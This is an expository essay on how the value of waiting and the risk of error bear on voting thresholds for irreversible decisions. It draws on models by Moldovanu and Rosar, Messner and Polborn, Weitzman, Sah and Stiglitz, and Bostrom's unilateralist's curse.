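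Better science has two opposing effects in this model. It lets society adjust its later consumption to the true danger, which makes society better off on average and gives it less reason to make sacrifices now. But it also makes the amount of risk society takes on later vary more with what scientists report, which gives a cautious society more reason to make sacrifices now. The second effect depends on prudence, the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier. If *v* is the function that turns consumption into well-being, prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″ and absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′. Gollier and his colleagues conclude that better science justifies earlier prevention only if *P* is at least 2*A*. For the standard functions with constant relative risk aversion γ, *P* is (γ + 1)/*x* and *A* is γ/*x* at consumption *x*, so the condition holds only if γ is at most one.

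In their simulations, the effect of better information depends heavily on γ. With γ at 0.5, early consumption falls from 10 when no information is expected to 4 at the highest level of information they considered. If society also cannot clean up what it has already released, consumption falls below 2. With γ at 2 and no such irreversibility, better information raises early consumption. With irreversibility, more information reduces consumption slightly at some levels and raises it at others.

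Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that economists had become too doubtful about the case for flexibility. They argued that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary, so expected learning may still favour caution where the condition fails. The mixed result with γ at 2 fits their point, since more information did reduce consumption over part of the range. They also reconsidered another of Epstein's apparent exceptions, a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. In some cases, the prospect of better information leads this firm to order more machines. They showed that when workers are poor substitutes for machines, buying more machines is the flexible choice because it lets the firm choose from a wider range of output later.

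They accept that the savings model is a real exception, but call it somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice. In their simulations, the exception comes from people's reluctance to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another, not from risk aversion itself. It is hard to be confident that such people are rare. Standard models use a single number for the strength of both attitudes, and any value above one produces the exception. Gollier and his colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100.

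The firmest result for a consent rule concerns all-or-nothing actions. If the laboratory must either release its gene drive or keep it in the cage, the prospect of better trials can only strengthen the case for waiting. The same argument doesn't apply to a treaty that limits emissions year by year, because expected progress in climate science could justify either lower or higher emissions today. The expected damage might still be large enough to justify deep cuts.

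### The precautionary principle and the size of the premium

Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Gollier and his colleagues call the principle "devoid of practical content" but accept that its general message is clear.

Sunstein offers a narrower version, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, based on the theory of financial options. An investor might buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine today, because owning the land preserves the chance to mine if costs fall. Similarly, regulators who face an irreversible loss of unknown size and likelihood should be willing to pay to keep the ability to prevent it. In a later paper, Sunstein describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information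 comes in.

Paying the premium to keep a later choice open can mean either waiting or acting now. A government that postpones a dam gives up some years of electricity. With climate change, preserving the choice may require spending heavily to lower emissions now, because greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Sunstein contrasts "act, then learn" with the more tempting "wait and learn".

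The principle's weakness is that it does not specify how large the premium should be. Sunstein himself calls it "admittedly vague". It supports a small payment to protect a rare orchid and an enormous one to protect the climate, but it gives officials no way to determine the limit. In the dam example, the right premium is 30 units if the chance of a collapse is one half, 10 if it is one quarter, and nothing if it is one eighth or less. Biologists whose estimates spanned that range could all endorse the principle and still disagree about whether to build. Gollier and Treich add in *Option Value and Precaution* that the principle's economic basis is weak because other effects interfere with the value of flexibility, and that the principle is highly complex to apply.

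The principle can still be useful because it requires a regulator to find out what they would learn by waiting, when they would learn it, and whether the project must go ahead for them to learn it. These questions are easier to answer than how likely a collapse is, and an unfavorable answer to any of them is enough to reject a request for delay. The principle is much less useful as a rule for voters, because someone would still have to choose the probabilities that determine the premium.

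Every calculation in this section is for a single decision-maker who bears all the gains and losses and trusts one set of estimates. Ten people with the same stakes and beliefs would all reach the same conclusion about the dam, so requiring all ten to consent would add paperwork without changing the decision. Gollier and his colleagues suggest that the precautionary principle might also protect society against opportunistic decision-makers whom it cannot fully monitor, but they leave that idea for later research. Broader consent may matter when people have different stakes, as when a dam would flood one valley to supply electricity to a distant city.

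## How the value of waiting sets the voting threshold

In the earlier dam example, a government deciding alone would do better to wait for the biologists, but a group of voters with the same average prospects may build anyway. This is because those who gain from the dam this decade vote on their own gain, which is larger than the average, while everyone shares the value of being able to decide later. A higher voting threshold can correct for this. How high it should be, and whether it should be lower for reversible projects, depends on what voters stand to gain or lose and what they expect from one another.

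### A repeated vote with one irreversible option

In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, a large electorate votes each period on whether to keep a reversible arrangement or take an irreversible step, which ends the voting. Under the reversible arrangement, each person gets ½ a unit per period. After the step, each person gets 1 unit in periods when the new arrangement suits them and nothing otherwise. The share of people the new arrangement suits, *p*, changes at random with events such as a recession or a pandemic. Before each vote, people learn the current share and whether they are among the winners, but today's winners are no more likely than anyone else to win later. People discount the future by a factor of *d* per period.

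If voters could undo the step, the best policy would be to take it whenever *p* is above one half, which is what a simple majority does. An irreversible step also uses up the chance to decide again next period. If that chance is worth *D*, society should take the step only when the average gain today, *p* − ½, is at least *D*. The best cutoff is therefore

*p\** = ½ + *D*

To work out *D*, a planner can look one period ahead. If next period's share of winners is above *p\**, society will take the step then, and waiting will have made no difference to that period or to later ones. If the share is below *p\**, society will hold back and be better off by *p\** − *p* than if it had already committed itself. *D* is the average of these savings, discounted by one period:

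*D* = *d* × E[max(0, ½ + *D* − *p*)]

E stands for the average over all possible shares. Suppose, for example, that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average saving is then *p\**²/2, so *p\** − ½ = *d* × *p\**²/2. The solution is *p\** = (1 − √(1 − *d*))/*d*, which gives the following thresholds.

| Discount factor | Best threshold | Chance that a given vote passes | Average number of votes until one passes |
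|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 41% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 76% | 24% | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 91% | 9% | 11 |
| 0.999 | 97% | 3% | 33 |

The threshold rises with the discount factor because patient people can afford to hold out for a period in which almost everybody gains.

Voters would not apply this cutoff without a rule. Each current winner gains ½ unit by taking the step now, which is always more than *D* in the example, so all the winners vote yes, even when they are a bare majority and the average gain is close to zero. Because the share of yes votes equals the share of winners, a threshold of *p\** makes the group act exactly when a planner would.

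In the British referendum of June 2016, 51.9 percent of voters chose to leave the European Union. In the uniform example, a threshold low enough for that vote to pass would be right only if people gave the next period less than about a seventh of the weight they gave the present one. Montenegro's 55 percent rule would be right for a discount factor of about 0.33, and a two-thirds rule for a discount factor of 0.75.

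These figures depend on the time between votes. With a yearly discount factor of 0.97, the best threshold is 85 percent if people can vote every year. If they can vote only once a decade, the per-period discount factor falls to 0.74 and the best threshold to 66 percent, because a refusal means waiting ten years to vote again.

The threshold depends at least as much on how widely the share of winners varies. If the share only varied between 40 and 60 percent, the same reasoning would give a threshold of 55 percent for a discount factor of 0.9 and 58 percent for 0.99. Such a country would never take the step if it adopted the 76 percent rule from the table. Montenegro's rule may therefore have been far too low or about right, and finding out which would require estimating how much the gains from independence were likely to shift.

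Moldovanu and Rosar's argument also depends on voters being polarized. It requires the median voter, the person in the middle of the range of opinion, to be more eager to act than the average gain justifies. A 2019 version of their paper extends the argument to cases where many people have only moderate stakes. If there are enough such people, the median voter can be less eager to act than a planner would be, which weakens the case for a supermajority.

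### When the group should never act

The uniform example concerns a step that suits half the population on average. Moldovanu and Rosar obtain a stronger result for steps that suit fewer than half. Let *m* be the average share of winners over time. The most favorable moment to act is a period in which everybody gains. Acting then brings each person 1 unit now and *m* units in an average later period, while the existing arrangement brings ½ a unit in every period. Adding up the discounted amounts, never acting is at least as good if

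*d* ≥ 1/(2(1 − *m*))

For *m* = 45 percent, this means a discount factor of at least 0.91. With a factor of 0.95, acting at the best possible moment is worth 9.55 units per person, while never acting is worth 10.

Today's winners would then also prefer that nobody ever take the step, but they may still vote for it. A winner who expects the others to take the step as soon as a majority gains from it will think that refusing today only delays it by a couple of periods, so she may as well collect her half unit now. If all the winners reason this way, they bring about the result they expected. If they instead expect everyone to vote no in future, they also vote no today. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no voter would do better by changing only their own vote.

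A high enough threshold removes the bad equilibrium. When a step needs a large majority, it is unlikely to pass soon, so winners can no longer treat it as inevitable. In an invented example, *m* is 45 percent, the discount factor is 0.95, and the likelihood of each share of winners falls in a straight line as the share rises, with a share near 0 almost twice as likely as a share near 1. The bad equilibrium still exists at a threshold of 75 percent but not at 76 percent.

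Setting the threshold too low can cause very large losses. In the same example, people who vote by simple majority and end up in the bad equilibrium lose about 0.7 units each compared with never acting. If the discount factor is 0.999, they lose about 50 units each, because they must live permanently with an arrangement that is slightly worse on average. Moldovanu and Rosar prove that in some settings this loss grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

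A threshold that is too high does much less harm in their model. When the step suits more than half the population on average, the loss from an excessive threshold tends to a limit below one unit per person as the discount factor approaches 1. The loss stays small because some of today's losers start voting yes. Suppose the step suits 55 percent of people on average. A current loser gives up half a unit by taking it now but expects to gain 0.05 units in each later period. If refusal would mean waiting well over ten periods for the next large majority, she is better off accepting the loss today.

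This difference gives the writers of a constitution a reason to choose a high threshold when they are unsure of the numbers. The reason is weaker where the same people lose every time. A region that expected to lose in every period would never vote yes, and under a high threshold it could block a beneficial step permanently. Moldovanu and Rosar accept that simple majority is best if each person's position never changes. They also find that current winners are more eager to act when they are less likely to remain winners, which strengthens the case for a supermajority as long as the best policy stays the same. Applying this to a real decision would require judging how lasting the divisions are, since exporters and fishing communities, for example, may know quite well which side of a trade border they will prefer in twenty years.

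### Two consecutive votes and two-sided margins

A constitution's writers would need to do less of this estimation if they had a procedure that works at many thresholds. Rogoff argued that Britain should have required two popular votes at least two years apart, followed by a 60 percent vote in the House of Commons. In the 2019 version of their paper, Moldovanu and Rosar analyze a simpler form of his idea, in which the irreversible step needs a majority in each of two consecutive periods.

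Under the requirement, a yes vote in the period after a refusal can only make the step possible one period later, so nobody can gain immediately. Winners and losers therefore judge the proposal in the same way, by its later consequences. If never acting is best, they all vote against making the step possible. This removes the bad equilibrium at any threshold, including a simple majority.

Requiring two votes can delay action when acting is right. After one refusal, the group cannot act in the next period even if almost everyone would gain. Moldovanu and Rosar find that two simple majorities often do better than two supermajorities, because a higher threshold makes a refusal, and the delay that follows, more likely. This finding supports Rogoff's idea of repeating the popular vote more clearly than it supports also raising the threshold.

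Another procedure lets the reversible option win for good. Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for leaving the EU, said before the referendum that a 52 to 48 percent win for remaining would be "unfinished business", but that a two-thirds vote to remain would end the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar turn this into a rule with a two-sided margin. The group takes the irreversible step if it wins by the required margin, gives it up permanently if it loses by that margin, and otherwise votes again in the next period.

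The option of permanent refusal removes the bad equilibrium when people care enough about the future. Suppose voters fear that the group will sooner or later take a harmful step. In a period when most of them are losers, they have good reason to vote to rule it out for good. Today's winners foresee this, so they no longer regard the step as inevitable and prefer to hold off. In the invented example with *m* = 45 percent, this works for any discount factor above about 0.946. At 0.95, a margin of 55 to 45 would protect the group as well as one of 75 to 25, whereas a one-sided rule needs 76 percent.

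A two-sided margin doesn't help the group decide when to take a step that is sometimes worth taking. The threshold for that still has to be *p\**. The procedure also needs an institution that can bind its successors to a refusal, which makes the refusal irreversible too. But the procedure treats both sides alike, and Moldovanu and Rosar think this could make it easier to adopt than a rule that favors the status quo.

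Officials could also wait for more votes before closing a single ballot. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (October 2026) extends the idea of an option value to a ballot in which votes arrive gradually. In its model, a planner keeps the ballot open while the lead is small compared with the remaining uncertainty and closes it once the lead passes a critical size. That size depends on how many people have voted and how much time has passed, because waiting is worthwhile only if enough votes are still to come. The rule requires the same lead for yes as for no, but a natural change for an irreversible proposal would be to require a larger lead to accept than to refuse.

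### When projects differ in how much is at stake

In Moldovanu and Rosar's main model, every winner gains half a unit and every loser loses half a unit, so counting votes amounts to adding up gains and losses. Messner and Polborn let the two amounts differ. In their model, an odd number of voters faces a project that can run for two periods, and both periods count equally. A winner gains 1 − *c* in a period and a loser loses *c*. Voters know *c*, but the constitution sets one threshold for all projects. Their main numerical result assumes that each voter has an even chance of winning in each period and that *c* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

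If voters must decide once and for all in the first period, simple majority is the best rule. Everyone supports a project with *c* below ¼, since even a current loser expects a net gain over the two periods, and nobody supports one with *c* above ¾. The threshold matters only for projects in between. On average, a current winner expects to gain ½ from these projects and a current loser expects to lose ½, so the stakes are equal and the larger side should win.

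The option to wait distorts these votes. Suppose a large group is considering two projects and *c* is 0.2, so that winners gain 0.8 and losers lose 0.2. A current loser who accepts the project loses 0.2 now and expects to gain 0.3 next period, for a total of 0.1. If she refuses, a simple majority will approve the project next period about half the time, so refusing is worth half of 0.3, or 0.15. She therefore votes against a project that would benefit her, hoping to get it later without today's loss.

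Now suppose *c* is 0.8, so winners gain 0.2 and losers lose 0.8. A current winner who accepts the project gains 0.2 now and expects to lose 0.3 next period, for a total of −0.1. If she refuses, there is an even chance that a majority will impose the project next period, when she may be a loser, so her expected payoff is −0.15. She therefore votes for the project even though she expects it to make her worse off, because refusing would leave her facing a similar risk without today's gain.

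A higher threshold weakens both temptations by making approval in the second period less likely. Under a two-thirds rule in a large group with independent gains and losses, a project that failed the first time would almost certainly fail again. The loser would then accept the project with *c* = 0.2, and the winner would reject the one with *c* = 0.8. But some worthwhile projects with majority support would fail in both periods. Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold lies between 7/11 (63.6 percent) and two thirds, apart from rounding to whole votes. Simple majority, which was best without the option to wait, becomes the worst rule in the range from simple majority to unanimity.

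The option to wait can therefore leave a group worse off, as Gersbach first showed in an example with three voters. Messner and Polborn find that this also holds on average in groups of more than five, even when the group has chosen the best threshold for a decision that it can postpone. Such a group would do better with a single final vote by simple majority. The project with *c* = 0.8 shows part of the reason. Nobody would support it in a final vote, but all the current winners support it under simple majority when the group has the option to wait.

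A rule that lets a group delay is therefore justified only if the later vote uses the information gained by waiting well, even when the quasi-option value for a single decision-maker is high.

Messner and Polborn also consider letting the threshold differ between the two periods. The best combination is close to a simple majority at the first vote and at least 7/11 if the project comes back, and it stops the option to wait from being harmful on average. They doubt that it would work in practice, because supporters could present an old project as a new one to get the lower threshold. It would also be dangerous for irreversible steps with large common risks, because voters in the model learn only about their own gains and losses and never discover that the project would be a disaster for everyone.

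Requiring broad consent can even make people hurry. In an invented example, two factions must both approve a project from which one will gain 10 units and the other will lose 4, and each is equally likely to be the one that gains. Each faction expects to gain 3 units if they approve the project today. If they wait until they know who will lose, the losing faction will refuse, and both will get nothing. They therefore have a reason to commit before they find out.

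In this example, haste serves both factions well on average. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) describes a setting in which the same pressure can favor worse projects. One faction grows more pessimistic as time passes without news and will eventually withdraw its support. The other would like to learn more but votes yes just before that happens. If the project is worse, the first faction would withdraw sooner, so the second must approve sooner. A project that is worse for everyone can therefore be more likely to go ahead than a better one. Requiring both factions to agree does not ensure that they will use the time to learn.

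### Unequal penalties for too much and too little

The thresholds so far come from the value of deciding later. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, instead derives one from the unequal harms of doing too much and doing too little. His example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. He cites an estimate that offsetting this century's projected warming would cost around eight billion dollars a year, which a single medium-sized economy could afford. The country that wants the most cooling could then set the level for everyone. Weitzman calls this a free-driver problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem of cutting emissions, where each country has an incentive to do too little because of the cost.

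Each person in Weitzman's model has a preferred level of geoengineering, and loses λ for every unit above it and 1 − λ for every unit below it. He proves that the level with the lowest total loss is the one that survives a voting rule in which raising the level takes a share λ of the votes and lowering it takes a share 1 − λ. If too much geoengineering is three times as harmful as too little, λ is ¾, so three quarters must agree to raise the level and one quarter can lower it.

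An invented example with ten equally populous countries shows why the rule works. Each country prefers a different level, from 1 to 10. A country loses 3 points for each unit above its preferred level and 1 point for each unit below it. Moving from level 2 to level 3 harms two countries by 6 points in total and helps eight by 8, so it is worthwhile, and it gets the eight votes it needs. Moving from 3 to 4 would harm three countries by 9 points in total and help seven by 7, and it fails because it gets only seven votes. Returning to level 2 also fails, because only two of the ten countries would support it and the rule requires at least a quarter.

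| How the level is set | Resulting level | Total cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use geoengineering | 0 | 55 |
| Three quarters to raise, one quarter to lower | 3 | 37 |
| More than half to raise or lower | 5 | 45 |
| Any country may raise it alone | 10 | 135 |

In this example, letting any country act alone is much worse than forbidding geoengineering altogether. A different spread of preferences or a smaller penalty for overdoing it could reverse the order.

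Weitzman acknowledges that his result holds only if everyone has the same two penalties and each penalty grows linearly. He chose the ratio of three to one "somewhat arbitrarily" and mentions two thirds and four fifths as alternatives. He has no good answer for why a country would join an assembly that could outvote it, and he notes that there are few precedents for binding international votes.

The formula gives extreme answers when the harm from doing too much lasts a very long time. In the earlier example of a harm lasting ten thousand years, wrongly approving it was 1,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing a good action for a decade, which would mean a threshold of 99.9 percent. If the harm lasted a century, the ratio would be 10 to 1 and the threshold 91 percent. It would be a mistake to take these figures literally, because Weitzman's voters know exactly what they want and differ only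 in their circumstances, so the formula does not cover errors of judgement. It also applies to a level that people can raise or lower, whereas a gene drive release cannot be scaled back.

### Whether reversible actions should need less agreement

Moldovanu and Rosar's main model gives the clearest support for two tiers, because *D* is zero when voters can undo the step and positive when they cannot.

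Messner and Polborn find the opposite when they let voters repeal a project in the second period and vary the chance that repeal will be cheap enough to be worthwhile. With 51 voters, the best threshold is 34 votes, or two thirds, when repeal is never possible and 35 when that chance approaches one half. The threshold rises further as repeal becomes more certain but stays below three quarters.

This happens because the same threshold governs starting and ending a project. If repeal is always possible, a project under simple majority runs in any period when winners are the majority. In a large group with independent gains and losses, winners are almost always close to half the voters, so the average gain per person is about ½ − *c*. Since the vote does not depend on *c*, good and bad projects are equally likely to run, and voters gain roughly nothing on average across all projects.

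Under a supermajority rule, hardly any project changes status in the second period. Voters know this, so they judge each project as if it were permanent. Only projects with *c* below about ¼, from which even current losers expect to gain, pass. The average gain across all projects, counting rejected ones as zero, is about 0.19 units per person. The higher threshold rejects many projects that would have helped a majority, but it approves those whose winners gain much more than the losers lose.

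A defender of two tiers might object that Messner and Polborn's rule makes reversible projects almost irreversible, and that a fairer test would make repeal easy. Suppose, under their assumptions, that a large group needs a supermajority to start a project but only a simple majority to end it. Current losers then support a project only if *c* is below about one sixth, because the good projects they accept may later be cancelled. The average gain is about 0.10 units per person, compared with 0.19 under the single high threshold and zero under simple majority throughout. The difficulty of repeal therefore explains only part of their result, and the rest comes from better selection of projects at the start.

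The two models differ mainly in how well a vote count measures a project's value. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* turns this into a formula for committees that consider a series of random proposals. The best threshold equals the probability that a given member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal. If proposals typically burden one member in five heavily and give the other four slightly more than the average benefit, the threshold should be 80 percent, whether or not the proposals are reversible.

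Compensation offers a way around this problem for many reversible projects. Messner and Polborn assume that winners cannot pay losers, but they note that if people could observe one another's gains and make such payments, any majority rule would approve a project exactly when its benefits exceeded its costs. The river town can pay its neighbor for a lost harvest, which is fairly easy to measure, but no payment could compensate people who lose something irreplaceable. A lower threshold for reversible actions is therefore easier to defend if it comes with a duty to compensate losers, and harder to defend where losses are private feelings that nobody can verify.

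Even with compensation, none of the three models supports letting a single actor go ahead with a reversible project. Moldovanu and Rosar recommend no threshold below one half for starting anything. They observe that a smaller share could be best when winners gain more than losers lose, but they set such rules aside as politically unrealistic. Messner and Polborn exclude thresholds below one half because they would be unstable. Their formula for a single final vote could otherwise give a threshold as low as a tenth. If everyone knows that *c* is 0.3, the project is worth starting as long as a tenth of the voters are current winners. But that threshold is for projects that everyone already knows to have small losses and large gains, whereas an actor with an initiative right would make that judgement alone.

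Weitzman comes closest to giving a minority the power to act, since one quarter of the votes can lower the level of geoengineering. This is a power to undo, granted because doing too much is the more harmful mistake. He expects no stable outcome if every country can start geoengineering and every other country can freely reverse it. Even when reversal is easy, therefore, an initiative right works well only if the actors have some way to stop undoing one another's decisions.

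A better argument for a low threshold comes from a model in which people learn by trying. Moldovanu and Rosar describe 1991 work by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik on reforms that voters can repeal and whose effects become clear only after adoption. Voters who adopt a bad reform find out and repeal it, but voters who reject a good one learn nothing and keep rejecting it. Simple majority rule is then biased towards the status quo, whereas it is biased towards adoption when the reform is irreversible and voters would learn its effects even without adopting it.

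## How requiring more people to agree filters out mistakes

The voting thresholds derived so far apply to people who want different things. People who want the same thing can also disagree when some have the facts wrong. If several people must agree before anyone acts, one person's mistaken approval does no harm unless others make the same mistake. How strict the requirement should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and whether people make mistakes independently.

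### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences or help somebody build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse, since he may have acted only because he was more optimistic than the others, without being selfish or careless.

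A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. If bidders' guesses about an item's value are right on average, the highest guess is probably too high, so the winner overpays.

In Bostrom and his colleagues' model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the action plus an independent random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 15.9 percent chance of judging the action good. The chance that at least one actor takes the action is about 50 percent with four actors, 58 percent with five and 97 percent with twenty, although none of them is biased. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes the opposite effect, in which the average estimate of reasonably good, independent judges tends to get closer to the truth as the group grows, even as their highest estimate gets further from it.

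A veto creates the opposite problem. If every signatory must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, the most pessimistic signatory decides the outcome, and good treaties fail too often.

### One approval or several

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising a pair of fallible evaluators. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either evaluator approves it, while in a hierarchy both must approve. The two arrangements give the same result whenever the evaluators agree, so the choice depends on whether projects approved by only one evaluator are worth doing on average. If good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the polyarchy does better when an evaluator is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

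With three or more evaluators, there are rules between requiring one approval and requiring all of them. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses a committee of *n* members that accepts a project if at least *k* approve. Its method gives exact answers for an invented example with five actors. Each actor gives a project a score of +1 if it is good or −1 if it is bad, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An actor who approves every project with a positive score is wrong 15.9 percent of the time. Good and bad projects are equally common, and approving a bad one loses *L* times as much as approving a good one gains.

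| Approvals needed | Bad projects that pass | Good projects that pass | Best rule when *L* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.0002 to 0.0067 |
| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% | 0.0067 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.19 to 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.28% | 81.9% | 5.3 to 149 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% | 149 to 4,200 |

The last column comes from weighing approvals against refusals. An actor is 5.3 times as likely to approve a good project as a bad one (0.841/0.159), and 5.3 times as likely to refuse a bad project as a good one, so each refusal cancels one approval. Four approvals and one refusal leave a net three approvals, so the odds that the project is good are 5.3³, or 149 to 1. The group should go ahead only if these odds are greater than *L*. If *L* is above about 4,200, even five approvals are not enough, and the group should refuse every project of this kind until it has better evidence.

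With the earlier figures for a lasting harm, *L* is 10 if the harm lasts a century, so four of the five should have to agree. If it lasts ten thousand years, *L* is 1,000, so all five should have to agree.

For a reversible project, *L* is the cost of undoing it as a share of what a good project brings in. One approval is the best rule only if *L* is below 0.7 percent. If removing the river town's flood panels and paying for the neighbour's lost harvest would cost a tenth of what a successful barrier is worth, the best rule would require two approvals.

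An initiative right looks even worse as the number of possible actors grows. If nine of ten actors have examined the project and rejected it, the tenth's approval is enough only if *L* is below about two millionths. But most towns on the river will never have considered a removable barrier, and their silence isn't evidence that it is a bad idea. The curse applies most clearly to opportunities that many people have noticed and passed up.

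### The cost of asking

The example also leaves out the cost of collecting opinions. Sah and Stiglitz note that if there were no such costs, an organisation could easily select projects without error. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) likewise concludes that enough decision-makers in the right arrangement could decide perfectly, as long as each one does better than chance.

The arithmetic of errors best supports the two-tier rule when the burden of obtaining approvals is counted. When the loss from undoing a bad project is a tenth of the gain from a good one, requiring two approvals instead of one is worth about 1.9 percent of a good project's gain for each proposal. If the burden of obtaining the second approval is greater than that, the group does better to let anyone act. When *L* is 10, requiring four approvals instead of one is worth about 2.8 times a good project's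 gain, which is about 150 times the benefit in the first case. A meeting may take about the same effort in both cases, so it can be worth holding for a gene drive but not for the flood barrier.

Asking people in turn and stopping at the first refusal takes fewer opinions than asking everyone. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that requires unanimity, but its higher levels evaluate only what the lower levels have approved. In the five-actor example, asking one actor at a time takes 2.4 opinions on average instead of five.

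### Restraint without a vote

Actors who know about the unilateralist's curse could correct for it themselves. Bostrom and his colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to remove the group's bias. The same principle applies to people who can block an action alone.

One way for an actor to follow the principle is to ask what they would believe about a project if all the others had judged it harmful. A sensible bidder at an auction does something similar, bidding what the item would be worth if everyone else had guessed lower. In one of the paper's examples, the project's true value and the actors' errors in estimating it both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate an actor should require before going ahead rises from zero for a lone actor to 0.54 when there are two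 and 1 when there are four.

In the five-actor example, this kind of restraint works well. If *L* is 1 and each actor goes ahead only with a score above 1.14, bad projects pass 7.8 percent of the time instead of 57.8 percent, while 94.7 percent of good ones still pass. A majority vote does only slightly better. When *L* is 10, the best cutoff is about 1.7, which lets through 1.7 percent of bad projects and 75 percent of good ones. Requiring four approvals is then clearly better, letting through 0.28 percent of bad projects and 82 percent of good ones. A formal rule therefore improves on self-restraint more when mistakes do more harm.

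*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, argues that people are wrong to think the unilateralist's curse affects every group of agents. The objection holds for actors who adjust for the curse correctly, but to do that they must estimate how many others could act and how accurate everyone's judgments are. Bostrom and his colleagues doubt that people can usually make these estimates.

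A result from Sah and Stiglitz seems to favour letting people act alone. When evaluators choose their own standards, those in a polyarchy are stricter because they know that nobody will recheck a project they accept. In one example, where good and bad projects have equal stakes, the polyarchy does better than the hierarchy when fewer than half of all projects are good, because a good project that one strict evaluator rejects gets a second chance with the other. But the errors in this example have a fixed maximum size, so a strict enough evaluator can exclude every bad project. With bell-curve errors, no score is high enough to prove that a project is good, so even the worst projects get a second chance of being accepted.

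People can also keep their own opinions and let someone else decide. The paper on the curse calls this "comply in action, defy in thought". Its deliberately silly example is a norm that only the tallest person able to act may decide. In the five-actor example, this norm would cut the share of bad projects that pass from 57.8 to 15.9 percent, because only one person's error could cause harm. A group could also hold a majority vote. If its members cannot communicate, they could adopt a rule that each acts only if they believe a majority would approve.

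In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists showed that such restraint is possible. They agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced widely accepted guidelines for resuming the work. The pause lasted only months, though, so the case is weak evidence about whether researchers would accept a permanent refusal.

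### Why unanimity can fail

The table assumes that people vote according to their own judgement. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that jurors who all want a correct verdict may have reason to vote against their own judgement. Under the unanimity rule, such voting can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

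The five-actor example shows how this happens. Suppose *L* is 10 and all five must approve. An actor who thinks the project is bad knows that her vote matters only if the other four approve. If they have voted honestly, their approvals outweigh her doubt and the odds that the project is good are 149 to 1, so she should approve. But the others can reason the same way, and if everyone always approved, the approvals would give no information about the project. In equilibrium, an actor who has doubts approves about one time in five.

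Bad projects then pass 0.35 percent of the time, 35 times the rate under honest voting, and only 51 percent of good ones pass. If four approvals are required instead, 0.28 percent of bad projects and 82 percent of good ones pass, and nobody gains by voting against their own judgement. Under unanimity, adding voters raises the share of bad projects that pass towards 0.75 percent and lowers the share of good ones towards 40 percent.

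This undermines a natural argument for the strictest possible upper tier. If jurors vote strategically, requiring more votes to convict sometimes increases wrongful convictions. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* starts from the legal writer William Blackstone's maxim that convicting the innocent is a worse mistake than acquitting the guilty. The maxim seems to justify a higher threshold, even at some loss of overall accuracy, to reduce wrongful convictions.

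*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three or six people, who decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less accurately. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people vote strategically, but weaker evidence that unanimity produces worse verdicts as a result.

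*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials and communication to the model. With either addition, voting honestly is the jurors' best strategy under some conditions, and unanimity then performs better than any other rule. When mistrials are possible, an acquittal also needs every vote. A juror's vote can then change the outcome when all the others want to acquit as well as when they all want to convict, so she can no longer assume that the others' votes outweigh her doubts. When jurors who share a goal can communicate, they can tell each other what they know instead of guessing it from how the others might vote.

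Whether unanimity is a good rule for irreversible actions therefore depends on the rest of the procedure. If voters cannot talk to one another, or if a single refusal ends the matter, the upper tier should probably require slightly less than unanimity. But discussion helps only if it is honest and fairly complete. Bostrom and his colleagues note that people often still disagree after everyone has been thoroughly briefed, and that sharing information may itself be the dangerous act, as it would be with the HIV discovery.

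### Large groups and shared errors

A small committee needs a much larger share of votes than a large electorate to filter out mistakes. When *L* is 1,000, a group of five actors must be unanimous, but 53 approvals are enough among 101 actors who are equally accurate and independent. The calculation depends on how many more people approve than refuse, so a margin of five votes is the same evidence in either group. Sah and Stiglitz likewise show that if both kinds of error are equally common, the best rule gets closer to a simple majority as a committee grows. If people are right only 55 percent of the time, 68 of 101 would need to approve, but only 518 of 1,001.

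If voters make mistakes independently, the risk of error is therefore no reason to require two thirds or three quarters of a large electorate to agree. Supporters of such thresholds need another argument, such as the value of deciding later or the possibility that voters make the same mistake.

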